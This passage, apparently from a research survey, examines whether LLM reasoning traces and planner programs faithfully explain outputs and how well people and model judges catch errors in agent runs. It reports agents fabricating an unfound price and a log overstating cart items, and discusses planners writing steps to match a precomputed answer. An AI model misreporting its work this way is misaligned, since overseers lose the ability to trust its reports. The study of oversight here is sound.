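Tuned prompts are usually at least on topic. Batorski and colleagues found that PromptWizard's prompts resembled the task descriptions much more closely than the unrelated prompts did. But a prompt can be on topic and still describe a procedure that the model doesn't follow. A paraphrase test can help here too. If a rewording with the same meaning loses most of the gain, the gain came from particular words, and a reader shouldn't treat the prompt as an explanation. Recording each module's standing prompt in the trace also helps, since a reader who sees only the planner's instruction may miss the text that had the larger effect.

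### Programs written for an answer that already exists

The Ohio River program came from GenerationPrograms' post-hoc mode, in which the planner writes a program to recreate a finished answer. This mode shows that a readable program may be little evidence of where a text came from.

Wan and colleagues tested it on LFQA, where people had marked the source sentences behind each reference answer. Citation F1 here measures how well the program's sentence numbers match those marks, not whether the sentences support the answer. The programs scored 47.4 for individual sentences, compared with 7.8 for asking a model for citations directly and 0.1 for matching sentences by similarity. Because those baselines are so weak, the 47.4 is more informative than the gap. The programs found many of the marked sentences but were also often wrong.

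When the modules ran these post-hoc programs, the new text was closer to the reference answers (ROUGE-L 50.7) than the text from the normal mode (32.3), where the planner doesn't have the reference answer. The post-hoc programs had played no part in producing the reference answers, but someone who saw only a program and its reference answer could easily believe that the program had produced the answer.

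In the post-hoc mode, the program is a reconstruction, much like a citation that a model adds after generating a claim. It is useful for checking the answer because it points to sentences and shows how they might fit together. But Wan and colleagues' statement that the program can serve as an explanation of the model's reasoning is too strong for this mode.

An executed program avoids this objection if the planner wrote it before the modules ran and the reader receives exactly the text that the modules returned. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a suitable test of whether a chain of steps produced its result, which is to replace an intermediate step with a false one and check whether the next step follows the replacement or the original input. In the pool program, an engineer could change B from "five months" to "nine months". `merge` has no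 access to S2, so C should contain "nine months" unless the instruction to `merge` mentions five. A model that writes its reasoning and answer in one call could still return "five months", because it has the original source.

Even then, the planner's reasons for choosing its steps remain hidden. It receives the question and every source sentence before it writes the first step, so it could work out a complete answer internally and then write steps that reproduce it. This would be the post-hoc mode with a hidden reference answer. The trace would look the same as if the planner had chosen each step on its merits.

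Rerunning the planner can reveal some of this influence. An engineer could delete S3, which no step uses, and ask for a new plan. If the plan changes consistently over several runs, S3 influenced it even though the trace never cites it. The engineer could also change a fact in S2 and check whether the planner's instructions change with it, which would show whether the planner had already put the answer into them. These tests show what the plan depends on, but not why the planner chose it.

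### Whether decomposition makes stated reasoning more faithful

Dividing a question into parts may make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, even without separate modules. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave final answers more consistent with their reasoning when they first answered subquestions. It also notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

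A small 2026 test in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* is less encouraging. It measured how often DeepSeek-V3.2's answers depended on individual reasoning steps when the model judged the sentiment of 100 sentences. Prompting the model to break down the sentiment indicators one by one raised this necessity score from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Asking it to explain why each step was necessary raised the score only from 14.1% to 15.4%, although the model wrote about five more steps. That gain could be noise, because the two starting scores differ by more.

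A large model can easily judge the sentiment of a sentence and may not need written steps to do it. The test also changed only the prompt, and the model could still see the whole sentence while it wrote each step. This result may not apply to a planner-and-module system, which separates the steps more strictly.

In ordinary written reasoning, an answer can depend on steps other than those stated as its support. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that such answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes reversed. Uncertainty could therefore help an engineer decide which final steps to test first, but it is a poor guide to earlier steps.

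Separate steps also help only if the question is divided correctly. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that 103 of 120 decompositions written by a 72B Qwen model preserved the original question and its intended steps. In the other 17, a module could have followed its instruction exactly and still worked on the wrong problem.

### Tying written explanations to a verifier

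Another approach is to train a model so that its explanation must contain information that software can check. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, had models write an explanation followed by a short claim, such as the running time of a piece of code. A program supplied the correct value. During training, a small classifier tried to predict that value from the model's internal activations over the explanation, and training penalized the model when the classifier was wrong.

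For code, the extra training raised the score for how well the model's activations carried the correct values from 28.6% to 98.6%. In a simpler artificial task, the activations also influenced what the model claimed. When the researchers copied them from one explanation into a run with another, the claim changed in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training.

The written explanations still gave the right running time only about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. For example, given code for selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item, one model correctly labeled the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its explanation described code that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass".

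Much of this failure comes from the training data, which deliberately paired code with explanations of other code, so the models learned to write mismatched explanations. The models were also very small by current standards. The more useful finding is that the near-perfect internal score did not reveal the problem. Increasing the weight of the extra training 10,000-fold didn't help either, because it constrained the activations but not the words.

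Finding the instruction's content in a module's activations would show that the module had processed it, but not that it had affected the sentence the module wrote. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding a model when a verifier confirms what the model wrote, but they haven't yet tested this.

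## Giving the steps to people and model judges who must verify

Testing an instruction's influence takes many reruns, and most reviewers can't rerun the pipeline. They get one finished run and have to decide from its steps whether to trust the answer.

Researchers use two tests to measure how much the steps help. In forward simulation, a reader sees the steps without the answer and predicts what the system returned. In prediction verification, the reader also sees the answer and judges whether it is correct. The earlier plan counts the pools with more than 500 members, although the question was about open pools. Its output is easy to predict because the filtered table has two rows. To judge whether the answer, 2, is correct, the reader has to notice that no step checks whether a pool is open. A clearly written plan makes the prediction almost automatic, but the missing condition can be just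 as hard to notice.

### Predicting what Plan-of-SQLs answered

Nguyen and colleagues ran both tests on Plan-of-SQLs, a system in which a model translates English steps into queries. For forward simulation, they recruited 32 volunteers, all computer science students. In each session, a participant chose one of four kinds of explanation and worked through ten statements from TabFact, guessing whether the system had judged each one TRUE or FALSE. Participants could take part more than once, and they gave 800 responses in total, about 200 for each kind of explanation.

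The test used four kinds of explanation. Plan-of-SQLs' explanations were English steps with highlighted tables, and Chain-of-Table's were function calls with tables. DATER's had a selected part of the table and a sentence of context, and Text-to-SQL's had a single query. Three GPT models took the same test, and the results table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Who predicted | Raw SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | Plan-of-SQLs |
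|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.7 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.7 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 78.2 | 79.6 | 85.3 |

English steps scored highest with both people and model judges, but their lead among people is uncertain. If all the responses were independent, the 6.5-point lead over DATER would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The real margin is probably wider, because each session's ten responses came from the same person. Participants also chose which kind of explanation they saw, so the groups may have differed in skill. The interface also had to warn them that Chain-of-Table numbers its rows from 0 and DATER from 1, a difference that could cause mistakes unrelated to the use of function calls.

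The explanations also differed in how they reached the final answer. Plan-of-SQLs ends with a rule, such as returning TRUE if exactly four rows remain, which a reader can check by counting the rows. Chain-of-Table and DATER give their last table to a language model, so a reader has to guess what the model concluded from it. This difference probably explains some of Plan-of-SQLs' 8.7-point lead over Chain-of-Table.

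A participant could also have predicted a system's answer by ignoring the explanation and working out whether the statement was true. With GPT-3.5, Plan-of-SQLs is right on 78.3% of TabFact, so someone who judged every statement correctly would have predicted 78.3% of its answers. Participants beat each system's own accuracy by 14.7 points with Plan-of-SQLs, 8.5 with DATER, 4.1 with Chain-of-Table and 19.0 with raw SQL, where the system was right only 64.7% of the time. On this measure, raw SQL helped these students the most, though a group that couldn't read SQL would surely have done worse with it. The calculation assumes that the statements in the study were typical of the whole test set.

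### Judging whether the answer was correct

Only model judges did prediction verification. The table gives the percentage of their verdicts that were correct. The last row is for a hypothetical judge that accepts every answer, so its score equals the system's accuracy.

| Judge | TabFact: raw SQL | TabFact: DATER | TabFact: Chain-of-Table | TabFact: Plan-of-SQLs | WikiTQ: DATER | WikiTQ: Plan-of-SQLs |
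|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.9 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 55.4 | 61.4 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 71.0 | 67.3 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Accepts everything | 64.7 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 52.8 | 54.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues point out that Plan-of-SQLs did best in five of the six comparisons. But on TabFact, every judge did worse than it would have by accepting everything, whichever explanation it was given.

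The last row depends on which model produced the answers. It uses GPT-3.5's accuracy because an earlier version of the paper names that model, run on the full test sets of 2,024 TabFact statements and 4,344 WikiTQ questions. If GPT-4o-mini had produced the Plan-of-SQLs answers, accepting every answer would have scored up to 83.5% on TabFact and 59.3% on WikiTQ. The judges would still have scored lower than that on TabFact and higher on WikiTQ.

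The judges do much better on WikiTQ. They beat the accept-everything score by 17 to 20 points with Plan-of-SQLs and by 12 to 21 points with DATER. Two of the three gain slightly more from DATER, so the evidence for English steps on this dataset comes mostly from the third, GPT-4o-mini.

Like the judges of instruction adherence, these judges may still be useful even though they are less accurate than a constant "yes". A judge that was right about 767 of 1,000 Plan-of-SQLs answers on TabFact might have caught 100 of the 217 wrong ones, or only 10.

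Every TabFact answer is TRUE or FALSE, so a judge that solves the statement itself and compares results will be right exactly as often as its own answers are. GPT-4o-mini answers 71.2% of TabFact correctly without any steps. It judged 76.7% correctly with Plan-of-SQLs' explanations, but only 55% to 61% with the other three kinds of explanation, so it might have done better without reading those. This comparison is rough because the two tasks used different prompts.

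The judges might also do better with a different prompt. Theirs asked them to analyze the explanation carefully but to answer with only "option1" or "option2". Judges tend to be more accurate when they write their reasons before the verdict, as Pan and colleagues found with checklists.

### What the English sentences contributed

Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the verification test with parts of Plan-of-SQLs removed, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the sentences. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge.

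| Version | TabFact | WikiTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.7% | 71.9% |
| Without natural-language planning | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| Without SQL execution | 64.1% | 66.5% |

Removing natural-language planning lowered scores by 8.7 points on TabFact and 5.7 on WikiTQ. This is the most direct evidence so far that English steps help a person, or at least a model, verify an answer. Removing SQL execution lowered scores by 12.6 and 5.4 points, so running the steps in software mattered more than the English planning on TabFact and about as much on WikiTQ.

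Removing a part can also change the answers, which complicates the comparison. When a language model instead of SQL transformed the tables, the system's accuracy on WikiTQ fell from 48.9% to 27.1%. If the judge saw answers from that version, it could have scored 73% by rejecting all of them, more than the 66.5% it achieved. A cleaner test would give judges the same answers, tables and highlights, with and without the sentences.

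These results also provide little evidence about people. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that model judges can stand in for human ones, because both found Plan-of-SQLs the easiest to predict and raw SQL the hardest. But this agreement covers only four methods on one task. People also scored 4 to 18 points higher than the models. They did better with DATER than with Chain-of-Table, while all three models did at least as well with Chain-of-Table.

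### What the reader sees and what ran

Participants saw the English steps, the intermediate tables and the highlights, but no SQL, so they couldn't compare a sentence with its query directly.

The highlights are better evidence of what the query did than the sentence is, because the sentence only describes the planned step. The harness adds a column of row numbers to the table before each query runs, then uses it to find the rows the query kept. It finds the relevant columns by searching the text of the query.

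Nguyen and colleagues found that no wrong answers came from mistranslated queries. But they classified only the wrong answers, and a mistranslated query can still give a right one. For example, a query that keeps pools with more than 600 members returns the same two pools as one that uses a limit of 500, so the answer would be right even though the explanation was wrong.

The fallback for failed queries is a more serious problem for a reader. At the rates given earlier, a language model answered about 64 TabFact statements and 590 WikiTQ questions directly. A reviewer needs a label on each of these answers, because even a neatly written plan does not show that the fallback was used.

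### People looking for errors

Some studies ask people to find errors. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) describes a small test of QPL, a notation that splits a database query into a plan of simpler steps. Four software engineers, each with more than five years of experience, judged whether 22 difficult queries matched the questions they were supposed to answer. Each engineer saw half the queries as QPL and half as SQL.

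Readers correctly judged 67% of the QPL plans and 34% of the SQL queries (p < 0.06). Half the queries were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored 50%, better than readers did with SQL. With only about 44 judgments for each format, the gap is suggestive at best. QPL is also a formal notation, so the gap favors splitting a query into steps, whether or not the steps are in English.

Layout can also affect how well people verify reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants found the faulty step in a model's reasoning 85.2% of the time when the reasoning appeared as an interactive graph, and 66.1% of the time when it appeared as ordinary text. They were a little faster with the interactive versions, but the difference was not significant. The interactive versions also had playback controls and a summary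 of the problem, and either could have helped as much as the graph.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning with different kinds of planted errors, and missing steps were the hardest to detect. People who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as people who had read flawless reasoning. The difficulty of detecting omissions matters particularly for plans, since four of the six planning errors that Nguyen and colleagues print are missing conditions.

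### Trusting plans that read well

The largest study of plans is *Plan-Then-Execute* by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025). They gave 248 people six everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a plan in English, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and 63 could only watch.

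Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The table shows the results for those who only watched.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
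| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People who read the plans could barely tell flawed ones from correct ones. On average, 86% trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one. Their trust matched the plan's quality 51% of the time, and trusting every plan would have scored 50%.

This is a little harsh on the participants, because the question was about the outcome. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the assistant usually got the right result anyway, so most people who trusted it were right to. The currency plan is a better example of misplaced trust. It put both transactions the user asked for in the same step, but the system could carry out only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, but a sentence that mentions both transactions looks complete to anyone who isn't thinking about how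 the software will run it.

Letting people edit the plans hardly helped. On the currency task, it raised the share of correct results from 0% to 10–13%. It also let people spoil good plans, and on the alarm task, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Having people approve each action was more useful for the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correct results still only rose from 6% to 23%.

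Participants who both edited plans and approved actions reported a heavier mental load, and He and colleagues paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned half hour. Neither editing plans nor approving actions made people's trust more accurate overall. GPT-3.5 is an old model and nobody's money was at stake, so the exact rates won't carry over to current assistants. Better models should write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be no easier to spot.

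### Following the process or checking the result

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form of a trace affects the errors people catch. It reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. All participants in the first two studies worked at a large technology company.

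The first study used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those 10, the agent had made up an estimate for the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

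The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation version gave a short written answer with links to screenshots. A specification had a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, or could say there wasn't enough information to tell.

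| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification and took longest with it. The percentages in the second column represent 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, and each summary had its own set of tasks, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. The participants' written comments are more persuasive. Those who approved a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

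That is a reasonable comment on a plan, but it has almost no bearing on whether the agent found the right price. A flowchart of sensible actions encourages people to judge the answer by the plan, because it leaves out the details where such errors occur. Removing the process didn't work either. Some participants found the specification disjointed, and they opened the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

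In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), users understood an agent's results better when they interacted with its steps than when they saw finished output, and they recognized their own reasoning in those steps. This recognition helps when the steps are right, but a reviewer may miss a wrong number because the method is familiar.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. Still, anyone who tests a new display by asking users how confident they feel could easily conclude that it works, even if it barely improves their accuracy.

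### Laying out the steps for a reviewer

These studies support giving the reviewer the same list of conditions that helps to check a plan before it runs, but with the results filled in. For the flawed count of open pools, it could look like this:

| What the question requires | Where the run deals with it |
|---|---|
| Only open pools | No step |
| More than 500 members | Step 1 kept Marsh Lane (900) and Eastfield (640) |
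| A count | Step 2 returned 2 |

This list shows the gap in the first row clearly, which the plan does not. The planner shouldn't write the list, though, because if it left the word "open" out of the steps, it could leave it out again.

The entries on the right should come from the actual tables and outputs wherever possible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made their summaries by hand and ticked a requirement if the agent's trace recorded it as done, even when it wasn't. An automatic checklist that used the same rule would have marked the pizza order as done.

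The display should list assumptions separately, because the question and the final answer may not mention them. For the reopening date, it should list "repairs began as soon as the pool closed". Participants praised the assumptions in the specification and sometimes used them to find errors. People who read long model reasoning in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also wanted shorter text with the assumptions and turning points highlighted. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents two data analysis tools that display assumptions. One pairs editable assumptions with the code for each step. The other lists the assumptions for the whole task first, then the plan, then the code. For a short text program, assumptions beside each step are probably easier to use, since a reviewer can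 compare them with that step's inputs.

Each instruction should appear next to its inputs and output. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents, criticizes displays that separate the sources from the log, because users then have to work out which source goes with which action. It also warns that complete logs bury the useful steps among failed searches and page loads. In the pool program, a reviewer could open C and see "One sentence, with the reason first" beside A, B and the finished sentence, then open B to reach S2. The steps should stay in the order they ran, since participants in the second Magentic-UI study found it hard to follow citations that reversed that order.

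Even the shortest view needs a visible warning on any step that failed a check, used up its retries, or fell back to a language model, because reviewers may not look much beyond the first few things on the screen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes interviews with 17 developers who mostly spot-checked their agents' work, and a study of four engineers whose attention declined as the task went on.

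Hiding the answer until the reviewer has gone through the steps may also help. Nguyen and colleagues withheld it in forward simulation because people tend to agree with a model and ignore its explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants who agreed with the model's judgment were less likely to examine its reasoning. None of these studies tested whether hiding the answer helps reviewers catch more errors, and it would add time, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

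An engineer can test whether any of this works by planting errors in explanations. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has a suitable design. Each participant sees some explanations with a planted error and others in their original form, then picks the faulty step or answers "No error" or "I cannot determine". The errors rotate between participants, so people see each format both with and without errors.

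A test of step-level instructions would compare the same program with and without the instructions, keeping the inputs, outputs and final answer identical. Some runs would contain an unsupported claim, some an ignored instruction, and some a missing step. Showing the instructions would almost certainly help judges catch an ignored instruction, because without them judges have nothing to compare the output with. But the instructions could make a missing step harder to notice if they make the plan look complete. The results should report errors caught, good runs rejected and time taken separately for each kind of error, since a single accuracy figure could hide a gain on one kind and a loss on another.
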